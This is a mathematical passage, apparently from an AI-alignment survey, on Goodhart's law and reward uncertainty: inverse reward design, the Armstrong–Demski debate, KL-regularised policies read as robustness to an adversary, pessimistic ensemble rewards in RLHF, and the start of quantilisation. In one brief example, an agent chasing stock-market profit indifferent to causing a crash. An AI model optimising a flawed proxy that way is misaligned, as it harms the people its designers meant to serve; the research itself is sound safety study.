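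Some follow-up work relaxes the set-up. *Active Inverse Reward Design* stresses that the true reward may come from a different space of functions than the proxies do, so a designer can write something simple while wanting something complex. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, which spares her from finding one that works in all of them. The method assumes that each reward depends only on the true one and on its own environment, so the agent can multiply the likelihoods:

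$$P(w\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N)\propto P(w)\prod_{j=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_j\mid w,\tilde M_j).$$

### When the evidence conflicts

Multiplying likelihoods can give a badly wrong answer if one of the models used to calculate them is mistaken. In another example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may only want to impress her friends, or she may want to eat well but give in to temptation. Suppose that one model gives her words a probability of 0.99 if she wants toast, 0.01 if she wants pasta and 0.00001 if she wants cake. A second model gives her past meals a probability of 0.00001 if she wants toast, 0.01 if she wants pasta and 0.99 if she wants cake. If all three desires are equally likely at the start, multiplying the likelihoods gives pasta a probability of 83 percent, although neither her words nor her meals favour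 it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the agent fall back on a broader distribution with four properties. It should include rewards that take each feature's weight from either source, in case the sources are wrong about different features. It should also include rewards whose trade-offs between features lie between those of the two sources. Where the sources lead to the same behaviour, rewards drawn from the distribution should mostly lead to that behaviour too. Finally, rewards drawn from it should lead to each source's behaviour about equally often.

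Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, works with behaviour instead of averaging the weights. It picks a fraction $b$ at random and simulates a set of paths, a fraction $b$ of them by optimising one source's reward and the rest by optimising the other's. It then finds a single reward function that would explain the whole set, and repeats this with new values of $b$. The researchers prove that optimising any reward from the resulting distribution does at least as well, by the true reward, as optimising the worse of the two sources.

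None of the methods they compared had all four properties in full. They illustrate the conflict with a kitchen in which the agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough for cake or toast, and can't undo either step. One source assigns cake a value of 3 and toast 0, the other reverses these values, and both assign pasta 1. An agent that trusts each source's overall recommendation should make dough and then wait, since dough can become either cake or toast. But if each source may be wrong about the food it rates highest, pasta could be best, and the agent should leave the flour as it is. An agent using their main method makes the dough, while one using a variant that mixes the sources feature by feature preserves the flour. Choosing between these priors requires first deciding how far to trust the sources.

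### Why the highest score disappoints

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* calls its most basic form "regressional". In this form, selecting actions with high proxy scores also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal, even when the proxy is right on average.

Let $U(a)$ be the true utility of an action and $\hat U(a)=U(a)+\varepsilon(a)$ its proxy score, where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the true utilities are. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest score and $a^*$ the one that is truly best. By definition $\hat U(\hat a)\ge\hat U(a^*)$. Averaging over the errors gives

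$$\mathbb E[\hat U(\hat a)]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[\hat U(a^*)]=U(a^*)\;\ge\;\mathbb E[U(\hat a)].$$

On average, then, the highest score is at least as high as the true utility of the best available action, and the true utility of the action with that score is no higher than the best action's. The agent should expect the action it chooses to have a lower utility than its score, because an action is more likely to be chosen if its score is too high.

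A Bayesian agent instead ranks actions by their expected true utility given all the scores, $m(a)=\mathbb E[U(a)\mid\hat U]$. Let $a_m$ be the action for which $m$ is highest. Once the agent has seen the scores, $a_m$ is fixed, so its expected true utility is simply $m(a_m)$. Averaging over all the scores the agent might have seen gives

$$\mathbb E[U(a_m)]=\mathbb E[m(a_m)].$$

On average, the agent gets what it expected. Choosing the highest $m$ does not select for upward errors, because $m$ already accounts for them.

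With normal errors the correction takes a simple form. Suppose that true utilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an action's error has standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $m(a)=\hat U(a)/(1+\sigma^2)$. Let the agent choose among fifty familiar actions, whose scores are fairly accurate, and fifty untried ones, whose scores are not. The best scores in each group would typically be about these:

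| | Error ($\sigma$) | Best proxy score | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar actions | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Untried actions | 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximises the proxy takes the untried action, expecting 5.0 and getting 1.0 on average. An agent that maximises expected true utility takes the familiar action and gets the 2.0 it expected. If all the errors had been the same size, both agents would have picked the same action and differed only in their forecasts.

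A team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, worked through many such cases. In one, which the *AISC team report* (2023) describes, the errors are normal but their size varies at random between actions. Expected true utility is highest at moderate proxy scores and falls back towards the prior mean at very high ones, since a very high score mostly reveals an action with a large error. (Errors with heavier tails can make the effect much worse.)

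### Armstrong's case for honest uncertainty

If a correct prior removes this disappointment, perhaps we can remedy Goodhart's law just by giving the agent all of our uncertainty, as Armstrong argued in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019). A robot has to cross a room, and its owners penalise it for running over a baby, so it avoids the baby but crushes the vases. Adding a penalty for vases would only move the problem to the next object nobody had mentioned.

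Armstrong instead proposes that the robot treat the baby as an example of what people value. From other labelled examples it might learn that people care about one object in six, each worth about a tenth as much as a baby, and choose a route that crushes few things of any kind. It can also learn how wrong its owners tend to be. Suppose they first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, while their regrets afterwards show that the right figure is one in three. The robot can notice the pattern and adopt one in three without waiting for further corrections.

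In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong adds that even extreme behaviour can be right. A robot gives credence 0.501 to a utility function that assigns 1 to each turn spent in the left-hand square, and 0.499 to one that assigns 1 to each turn in the right-hand square. The averaging rule sends the robot left forever. Suppose each function was equally likely to turn out the more probable one. Then, before it was known which one would, the rule had higher expected utility under both functions than going back and forth, which wastes turns in the middle, even though the result seems unfair to the right-hand function.

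Armstrong thinks this conclusion alarms people because they know things about human values that the example leaves out. The true utility function may be missing from the list or have too little credence. It may be harder to satisfy than its rivals, so the agent puts its effort elsewhere. Armstrong would solve this by rescaling the candidates. The true utility function may also have diminishing returns. If each further turn in a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the best policy keeps returning to both squares.

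It also helps if the robot can compromise. If a third square had a utility of 0.7 under the left-hand candidate and 0.5 under the other, its average utility would be 0.60, against 0.501 for going left, so the robot would choose the third square.

### Values that collapse when one part is missing

Human values may have more than mildly diminishing returns. Armstrong suggests that a world with twice as much friendship but no fun is not as good as a balanced one, and that a world without people is a failure, not merely a zero on the scale. On this view, a person's utility function looks more like the minimum of its components than their sum. For an agent unsure which components matter, Armstrong suggests a smoothed minimum over all of them, with different weights.

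For example, suppose an agent has 12 units of resources to divide among friendship, fun and freedom. It knows that only two of the three matter but not which two, so it gives each pair a credence of one third. If value is the sum of the amounts given to the two that matter, every division has an average value of 8, and even a tiny change in the credences could lead the agent to put all 12 units into one component. If value is the smaller of those two amounts, an even division has a value of 4 whichever pair matters. Giving 6 units to each of two components and none to the third has a value of 6 for one pair and 0 for the other two, an average of 2, so the agent divides its resources among all three.

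The minimum in this case runs over the components within each candidate, while the agent still averages across candidates. Armstrong defends that arrangement in a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. It sorts the variables that might matter into goods that trade off against each other, necessities such as the existence of conscious minds, and things such as suffering that become disastrous if they go below zero. Each candidate then has the form

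$$U=\Big(\sum_{\text{goods}}v\Big)\prod_{\text{necessities}}H(v)\;-\sum_{\text{dangers}}e^{-v},$$

where $H(v)$ is 0 if $v$ is negative and 1 otherwise, so that losing one necessity wipes out the value of all the goods. If 5 of 20 possible necessities are real and the agent can't tell which, losing one of the 20 costs it a quarter of the expected value of the goods.

Taking the minimum across candidates would treat all 20 as real, regardless of the odds. If only one of a trillion possible necessities were real, the agent would still refuse to risk any of them. If one had already failed, it would give up any amount of other goods for a tiny chance of restoring it. Armstrong argues that any good reason for caution can go into the candidates, where the agent can weigh it against other things. A commenter on the post objected that an enemy who hides landmines chooses their positions to do the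 most harm. Against such an opponent, the agent needs game theory, and a worst-case rule looks reasonable again.

Misjudging how many of the 20 variables are real usually does little harm to the average, because it changes parts of the utility function by a constant factor. Putting a variable in the wrong class is much worse. An agent that mistakes a necessity for an ordinary good may drive that variable below zero to gain more of something else, which reduces the true utility of the goods to zero.

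Armstrong accepts that Goodhart's law applies in full again if a variable is left out altogether. If friendship is missing from every candidate utility function in the resource example, the agent gives 6 units each to fun and freedom and none to friendship. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if every feature uses up a limited budget and the proxy always increases with the features it includes, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value.

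Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when maximising a proxy is harmful. In his example, true utility is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy produces about 4.25 units of happiness, the most the budget allows, and no beauty. This lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts with 3 units of each, but raises it slightly from 4 if the world starts with 2 of each. Maximising the proxy makes things worse whenever some omitted feature is so important that no feasible world without it is as good as the present one. Neth adds that using several proxies doesn't remove the danger, since they can all omit the same feature if nobody can measure it.

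### Demski's reply

Abram Demski (2019) observes in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a mixture of nearly right utility functions is also a nearly right utility function. If hard optimisation is dangerous for each of them, it is unclear why it should be safe for their average. The average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation before it breaks down, but that is a difference of degree. Averaging discourages the agent from causing a loss under one candidate utility function for a small gain under another, but it still permits a terrible outcome under one candidate in return for moderate gains under many.

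Armstrong's supporters can answer that, once the agent has put all its uncertainty into a prior, it can do no better than maximise the average. Demski replies that this holds if the true utility function is a draw from that prior, or if the prior captures the designers' exact beliefs. A programmed prior can at best be good enough. Many guarantees for Bayesian methods therefore rest on a weaker assumption, realisability, which requires only that the truth be among the hypotheses. Even this is doubtful for an agent that is a small part of the world it is trying to model. Without it, the agent's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence arrives.

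Demski then grants that the true utility function is on the list and asks how much credence it needs. Suppose every candidate's utilities run from 0 to 1 and the true candidate has credence $p$. The true candidate's worst outcome can have an average utility of up to $1-p$, if every other candidate assigns it 1, while its best outcome is guaranteed an average of only $p$. With $p=0.4$, the agent might therefore prefer the worst outcome to the best, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4. Credence sets the rate at which the agent trades one candidate's utility for another's, but does not reserve a share of the resources for each. The true candidate needs a credence above one half to guarantee that the agent won't prefer its worst outcome to its best.

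Even that threshold depends on the candidates covering the same range. In the three-action example, A's values run from 0.4 to 0.9 and B's from 0.2 to 1.0. If the agent gives A a credence of 0.6, Action 1 averages 0.62 and Action 3 averages 0.64. The agent therefore takes Action 3, the worst action under A, even though A is the more probable candidate.

Demski also separates Bayesian updating from calibration. An agent is calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. Suppose the agent choosing among a hundred actions is certain that all its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. It expects 4.0 from the untried action with a score of 5.0, and gets 1.0 on average. A calibrated learner would lower such estimates after enough overestimates. A Bayesian agent might not, because none of its hypotheses allows for larger errors,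 and updating only moves credence among the hypotheses it already has. However, calibration can't correct estimates for extreme cases that the agent has rarely met.

Demski does not conclude from this that uncertainty is useless. Uncertainty may justify more optimisation as the agent becomes surer of its objective, but only a limited amount at any point. Demski gives quantilisation as an example of such a limit. Quantilisation also randomises, which an agent may need to do against an opponent.

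### Armstrong's rejoinders

In the discussion below the post, Armstrong agreed that the argument needs realisability but thought designers could ensure it by defining the right utility function as the output of a stated procedure applied to facts about people, and by making the list of candidates so large that it must include that output. The agent would need only values that let it recognise problems when they arise, so it would not have to foresee them all.

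Armstrong also replied that the threshold of one half matters only if the true utility function is roughly linear in resources. In the example of friendship, fun and freedom, each candidate has a credence of only one third, yet each gets 4 of the 6 units of value it could have had alone. An agent that knows values are fragile doesn't easily sacrifice one of the candidates.

Demski accepted that more assumptions of this kind would help but hesitated over assumptions about resources. Demski found it more promising that the candidate utility functions with non-negligible credence have all been fitted to the same evidence. They should therefore agree about a good deal, which makes it harder to satisfy some while doing very badly by others, though Demski doubted that this was quite enough. A procedure can guarantee that its output is among the candidates without guaranteeing that the output is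 what people want, and Demski suspected that people don't exactly have utility functions.

Armstrong's reply about fragility is stronger than the one about realisability. It shows that a minority candidate can be safe when the candidates have the right shape, but the designers must first know that shape and list every component. Whether behaviour could reveal the shape or the components is a separate problem.

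### The same problem one level up

The AI Safety Camp team tried to combine the two positions. They concluded that an agent with an ideal belief about the true utility function can do no better than maximise expected utility, and that in this case Bayesian reasoning does overcome Goodhart's law. A real agent has only an estimate of the ideal belief. When it maximises expected utility under that estimate, it is again optimising a proxy, this time for expected utility under the ideal belief. The agent that underestimated its errors on untried actions was doing this. It corrected the raw scores by too little, then chose the action whose correction fell furthest short.

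The agent could add a layer of uncertainty about how far its belief differs from the ideal one, but that layer would also be an estimate. The team suspects that extra layers don't help, since an agent that could describe the errors in its prior should already have accounted for them in the prior. They still hope that Bayesian reasoning leaves a smaller gap for optimisation to exploit than the raw proxy does.

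The gap matters more for values than for ordinary facts, because an agent may have no reliable way to correct its beliefs about values once it is deployed. The actions it rates highest are also often ones the designers know little about. The team's best guess is that a good prior must capture everything the designers know about where the proxy is likely to fail, such as that killing people is unacceptable whatever the proxy score. They remained unsure how to specify such a prior.

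The discussion of another Armstrong post, *All I know is Goodhart*, considers a crude way to encode such knowledge. The designers could restrict the candidate utility functions to those under which a default policy is better than any policy that does suspiciously well on the proxy. This might only be a complicated way of telling the agent to settle for a good enough result.

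## Penalising distance from a trusted policy

Designers who can't specify where a proxy is likely to fail can still limit how far the agent departs from behaviour that people already trust. KL regularisation does this by penalising the agent for each departure. Developers of language models routinely use it when they train on human ratings, and the trusted policy is the model before that training.

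The formula also has roots in research on bounded rationality. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) uses it to describe a decision maker who starts from habitual choices and runs out of resources before finding the best option. The divergence measures how far deliberation has moved the choice probabilities, and β sets how strongly the formula penalises that movement. The decision maker does not know its full objective, but the unknown part is a penalty that reflects when its resources will run out. Using the divergence penalty to address uncertainty about what designers value therefore needs a separate argument.

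### The optimal policy and its two limits

An agent that maximises average utility minus the penalty has the objective

$$F(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\bar U(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\bar U(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\bar U(a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\bar U(a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)}+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

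$$F(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The agent therefore does best with $\pi^*$, which gives the objective a value of $\beta\ln Z$.

As β grows without limit, the exponential factors all approach 1 and the agent follows the trusted policy. As β approaches zero, the agent takes the action with the highest average utility among those that the trusted policy ever takes. An action with zero probability under $\pi_0$ has zero probability for every β.

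In the three-action example with equal credences, the average utilities are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.70. The agent's behaviour changes with β as follows:

| β | Probability of Action 3 | Expected utility if A is right | Expected utility if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (trusted policy) | 0.02 | 0.743 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.749 | 0.266 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.770 | 0.318 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.670 | 0.542 |
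| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.407 | 0.989 |

If A is right, weakening the penalty helps at first and then does great harm. The average utility ranks Action 1 above Action 2, as A does, so a little optimisation improves the policy by moving probability from Action 2 to Action 1. But the average utility overrates Action 3, and when β falls below about 0.07, the agent takes that action often enough to do worse than the trusted policy.

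The change is abrupt because utility enters through an exponential. The trusted policy takes Action 1 24.5 times as often as Action 3, while Action 3 has the higher average utility by 0.15. The agent prefers Action 3 once $e^{0.15/\beta}$ exceeds 24.5, at a β of about 0.047. (Doubling every utility would have the same effect as halving β, so β means little until someone has fixed the unit of utility.)

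Ortega and colleagues give a way to act on this policy without computing $Z$. The agent draws an action from the trusted policy and keeps it with probability $e^{(\bar U(a)-U_{\max})/\beta}$, where $U_{\max}$ is the highest average utility; otherwise it draws again. At β = 0.1 it always keeps Action 3, but keeps Action 1 only 22 percent of the time and Action 2 only 8 percent. It needs about six draws on average at β = 0.1 and 49 at β = 0.02, because under a weaker penalty it rejects more of the trusted policy's usual actions while searching for an unusual one.

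### Why the penalty helps with an unknown objective

Being unsure of its objective does not make an agent more careful if it only averages over utility functions. The penalty makes it careful about actions that the trusted policy rarely takes, which are often the ones where designers have had the least chance to compare the proxy with what they want. Always taking Action 3 incurs a penalty of 3.91β, compared with 0.71β for always taking Action 1.

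The trusted policy may also contain information about values that is missing from the list of candidates. People who would hate the results of Action 3 may never have written down why, but their dislike can still show in how rarely they take it. The penalty lets the agent use this information without working out why people dislike the results. This benefit depends on the trusted behaviour being acceptable, which is doubtful if $\pi_0$ only predicts what people do.

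The penalty harms designers whose values the trusted policy serves badly. If B is right, an agent with no penalty would take Action 3 and get 1.0, but at β = 0.1 it gets 0.318. The penalty favours A over B in this example even though the agent gives them equal credence.

The penalty does not depend on how uncertain the agent is, because the optimal policy still depends on the candidate utility functions only through their average. To make the agent more cautious when it is more uncertain, someone has to choose β accordingly or score uncertain actions differently.

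### The adversary implied by the penalty

Research in reinforcement learning gives a more precise reason to use the penalty by proving that a KL-regularised agent acts as if an adversary were about to lower its rewards, within limits. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) shows this for a single decision. The agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then subtracts an amount from each action's reward but incurs a loss that grows exponentially with that amount.

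Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a similar result for sequences of decisions when the agent gets a bonus for the entropy of its actions. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, covered any convex penalty. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, then brought these results together and described exactly which changes to the rewards a KL penalty guards against. (Both they and Ortega and Lee write β for the inverse of the β used here.)

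Let the adversary reduce the reward of action $a$ by $\Delta(a)$, where a negative reduction is an increase. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the penalty is equivalent to letting the adversary choose any reductions that satisfy

$$\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\le 1.$$

The worst choice for an agent with policy $\pi$ is

$$\Delta(a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The adversary thus cuts the reward of actions that the agent takes more often than the trusted policy does. The constraint forces it to raise the reward of some other action in return. The average cut under the agent's policy equals the penalty, $\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$.

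In the running example at β = 0.1, the adversary makes these changes to the rewards:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.700 |
| Agent's probability | 0.645 | 0.237 | 0.118 |
| Reduction | 0.027 | −0.073 | 0.177 |
| Utility after the reduction | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.523 |

Once the adversary has moved, all three actions are worth the same. Ortega and Lee proved that this always happens at the optimum, as it does in the equilibrium of a two-player game. The agent randomises because if it took one action more often, the adversary would cut that action's reward further.

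To see why no permitted change can do more harm, take any policy $\pi$ and any reductions $\Delta$. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}}{\pi(a)}\le\beta\ln\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}.$$

If the reductions satisfy the constraint, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the agent can't lose more than the penalty. Its expected true reward is therefore at least the value of the penalised objective:

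$$\mathbb E_\pi[r-\Delta]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

When the agent acts over several steps, the constraint applies separately in each state. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent gets 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A strongly penalised agent is robust to larger reward cuts, but its penalised objective has a lower value.

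### Which true utilities the guarantee covers

Suppose that A is right, so the average utility overrates Action 3 by 0.30 and underrates Action 1 by 0.35 and Action 2 by 0.15. At β = 0.1, the sum in the constraint is about 0.53, so the guarantee applies. It gives a lower bound of 0.523, and the agent gets 0.770. At β = 0.02, Action 3 alone contributes $0.02\,e^{15}$, or about 65,000, to the sum, so the guarantee no longer applies. The penalised objective is then 0.622, but the agent gets only 0.407. A satisfies the constraint only if β is above about 0.078.

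If B is right, no value of β is large enough. The constraint requires that the proxy not overestimate the trusted policy's value on average, but under B that value is 0.265 and the average utility gives 0.504. When the sum is $S > 1$, the inequality still guarantees a value, but one that is lower by $\beta\ln S$. For B at β = 0.1, the guaranteed value is 0.23, which is less than the trusted policy's 0.265.

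Even when the guarantee applies, the agent can do worse than the trusted policy. Suppose the averages for Actions 1 and 3 are correct but Action 2 is really worth 1.0. This change satisfies the constraint because it only raises a reward. The agent at β = 0.1 chooses Action 2 less often than the trusted policy does, so it gets 0.67 while the trusted policy would get 0.77.

The constraint also limits how common large errors can be. If it holds, the probability that the trusted policy takes an action the proxy overrates by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-t/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, actions overrated by 0.30 or more can make up at most 5 percent of trusted behaviour, and Action 3 makes up 2 percent. The guarantee therefore suits errors that become exponentially rarer as they grow, and it fails for heavy-tailed errors.

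The choice of penalty can change the robustness guarantee even when it doesn't change the behaviour. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the uniform policy $\pi_0$ lead to the same optimal policy, because their objectives differ only by a constant. But Eysenbach and Levine's constraint for the entropy bonus omits $\pi_0$, and so excludes the original reward. They also concluded that a larger bonus might make the agent less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute both results to the missing constant. When the constraint includes $\pi_0$, it allows the original reward, and a stronger penalty gives more protection.

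None of this requires a probability for each reward or any later discovery of the truth, so it applies to uncertainty about what the designers value as much as to uncertainty about facts. Values are in one respect the easier case, because the equivalence is exact for changes in the reward but not for changes in the world. Eysenbach and Levine tested a change in the world by training a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then putting an obstacle in the way. An arm trained with the entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got past, while one trained without it almost always hit the obstacle. To prove robustness to such changes, however, they had to train on a more pessimistic version of the reward, and they obtained only a lower bound.

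### Treating the reward as a distribution

So far the agent has averaged over its uncertainty before applying the penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a full distribution $p(r)$ over the reward of each response a language model might give. It derives two opposite answers to the question of which single number, the "effective reward", should represent that distribution in the penalised objective.

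One answer comes from reading the optimal policy as Bayesian inference. Let $\pi_0$ be a prior over actions, and imagine an event called success, which has probability $e^{r/\beta}$ after an action with reward $r$ (shifted so that no reward is above zero). By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given success is proportional to $\pi_0(a)e^{r/\beta}$, which is the KL-regularised optimum. If the reward is uncertain, the agent averages the probability of success over $p$. Matching the result to the usual formula gives

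$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\ln\mathbb E_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Because the exponential is convex, this is at least as large as the mean of $r$. Uncertainty makes an action look better, which is the opposite of what a designer worried about errors in the proxy would want.

The inflation arises because the agent conditions on success, which also shifts its beliefs towards rewards that make success likely. If this reasoning applies to A and B as whole candidates at β = 0.1, the agent's credence in A rises from 0.5 to 0.90 because the trusted policy scores well under A, even though the agent has learned nothing new about its designers. An agent that averages the reward directly avoids this shift.

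The other answer uses an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$ and pays for the change:

$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}}=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

The adversary's best choice is $Q(r)\propto p(r)e^{-r/\beta}$, by the same algebra as for the optimal policy with the sign of the reward reversed. The result is

$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}}=-\beta\ln\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

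which is never above the mean.

When the reward is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation has a simple form. Multiplying the normal density by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac r\beta=-\frac{(r-\mu+\sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac\mu\beta+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

The first term on the right is again a normal curve, so it integrates to 1 with the usual constant. This leaves $\mathbb E[e^{-r/\beta}]=e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and therefore

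$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}}=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The adversary lowers the mean reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ but incurs a penalty of half that amount, so the effective reward is the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. With β = 0.25, for example, a response with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has an effective reward of 0.62. The agent prefers a safer response with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, because its effective reward is 0.68.

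In practice the distribution often comes from an ensemble, a group of $K$ reward models trained separately on the same task. If they give scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$, the lowest of which is $R_{\min}$, then

$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}}=R_{\min}-\beta\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{-(R_i-R_{\min})/\beta}\Big).$$

As β approaches zero, the average inside the logarithm approaches the share of models that give the lowest score. Its logarithm stays finite, so the second term vanishes and only the minimum remains. As β grows, $e^{-x/\beta}$ approaches $1-x/\beta$, and the formula approaches the mean of the scores. Developers already used the mean and the minimum as rules of thumb, and a third rule subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the mean. When the scores are normally distributed, the formula matches this third rule exactly if λ = 1/(2β).

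Hahami and colleagues illustrate the limits with ten models, of which eight give a suspicious response a high score and two flag it with a low one. If the high scores are 1 and the low scores are 0, the mean is 0.8. At β = 1, the exact effective reward is 0.70 and the normal formula gives 0.72. At β = 0.1, the exact value is 0.16 and the normal formula gives 0. At β = 0.05, the exact value is 0.08, but the normal formula gives −0.8, which is far below any score in the ensemble.

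Ortega and colleagues had used the same family of formulas, with the sign of β reversed, to represent distrust of a model. They discuss the economist Daniel Ellsberg's finding that many people would rather bet on a box with a known mix of black and white balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No single prior explains preferring the known box for both colours. But if all mixes are equally likely and a win is worth 1, the pessimistic formula with β = 1 gives the unknown box a value of about 0.46 for either colour, against 0.50 for a box known to hold equal numbers of each.

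### Pessimism about A and B

In the three-action example, each reward has two equally likely values, one from each candidate. The following table shows the effective rewards at β = 0.1, along with how well a KL-regularised agent that used them would do:

| Effective reward | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Expected utility if A is right | Expected utility if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
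| Mean | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Inflated | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Deflated | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

Pessimism doesn't make Action 3 look bad here, since its worst value of 0.4 is higher than that of either alternative. It mostly moves the agent to Action 2, on which the candidates disagree least. The agent then does worse than the trusted policy if A is right, and gains almost nothing if B is right.

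Part of the problem is that the formula treats each action separately. The adversary can assume that B is correct about Actions 1 and 2 and that A is correct about Action 3, although neither candidate assigns that combination of values. An adversary who had to choose one set of credences for all three actions would be less powerful. If there were no penalty for departing from the trusted policy and the adversary could choose any credences, the result would again be 0.63, as in Grünwald and Dawid's worst-case analysis.

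The deflated agent also guards against two adversaries, since the penalty on its policy already implies one. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for both but say the two values can differ. One β controls how far the agent may move from the trusted policy, and the other controls how far the true reward may differ from what the agent believes.

The paper is theoretical and reports no training runs. It stresses that pessimism helps only if the stated variance tracks how wrong the reward might be. Reward models are usually trained on data that records only which of two responses a person preferred, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. When an ensemble of five models is used to estimate the variance, the typical error in that estimate is about 71 percent. The models can also share errors. If they all overrate the same response, they agree, and the formula hardly lowers that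 response's score.

### Whether every penalty has an adversary

Critics accept the adversarial reading but doubt that it favours the KL penalty over others. They argue that almost any sensible way of restraining an agent is the best response to some worst case, just as almost any sensible choice maximises expected utility under some prior. Ortega and Lee similarly concede that one can always construct an objective for which a given policy is optimal.

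Any policy $\pi$ that gives some probability to every action $\pi_0$ can take is the KL-regularised optimum when the utility of each action $a$ is $\beta\ln(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) uses this construction to prove that, for any collection of rewards, there is another reward whose entropy-regularised optimal policy has the best worst-case performance across the collection. According to the paper, finding that reward still requires solving the worst-case problem first.

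On this view, designers should ask which set of errors is plausible and then choose the penalty that guards against it. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) work in that order, deriving the penalty from a set of possible rewards. But to recover the KL penalty, they use a set that depends on the agent's policy, in which no action's reward can fall by more than $\beta\ln(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$. That limit is the penalty itself, which makes it hard to see as independent evidence about what errors to expect. The set that Brekelmans and colleagues derive is larger and, for a single decision, depends only on $\pi_0$ and $\beta$.

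Supporters of limited optimisation reply that designers can measure which errors are plausible. Designers can test the proxy on fresh samples of trusted behaviour to bound its average error there, then have the agent guard against every utility function consistent with that bound. The test then determines how strongly the agent is restrained, so designers don't have to guess, and the agent can optimise harder as the proxy improves.

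This works well when someone can check the proxy's scores against the truth. In the running example, a β above 0.078 keeps A in the set of rewards the agent guards against, but calculating that threshold required knowing how much the average utility overrates Action 3 if A is right. A hundred samples of trusted behaviour would include Action 3 about twice, and the designers would still have to say how valuable it was.

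## Quantilisation, or sampling from the best trusted actions

A KL penalty limits how far the agent's policy departs from the trusted one on average, but it may still make one action many times more likely. Quantilisation limits how much more likely any action can become. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 and presented it at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, which may not care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's agent looks for a profitable strategy among those a human trader could plausibly have used.

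### How a quantiliser chooses

A quantiliser needs a trusted policy $\pi_0$, an estimated utility for each action and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and keeps them from the top down until their probabilities under $\pi_0$ add up to $q$. If the last action would take the total past $q$, the quantiliser keeps only enough of that action's probability to reach $q$. It then divides the kept probabilities by $q$, so that they add up to 1, and samples an action from the resulting distribution.

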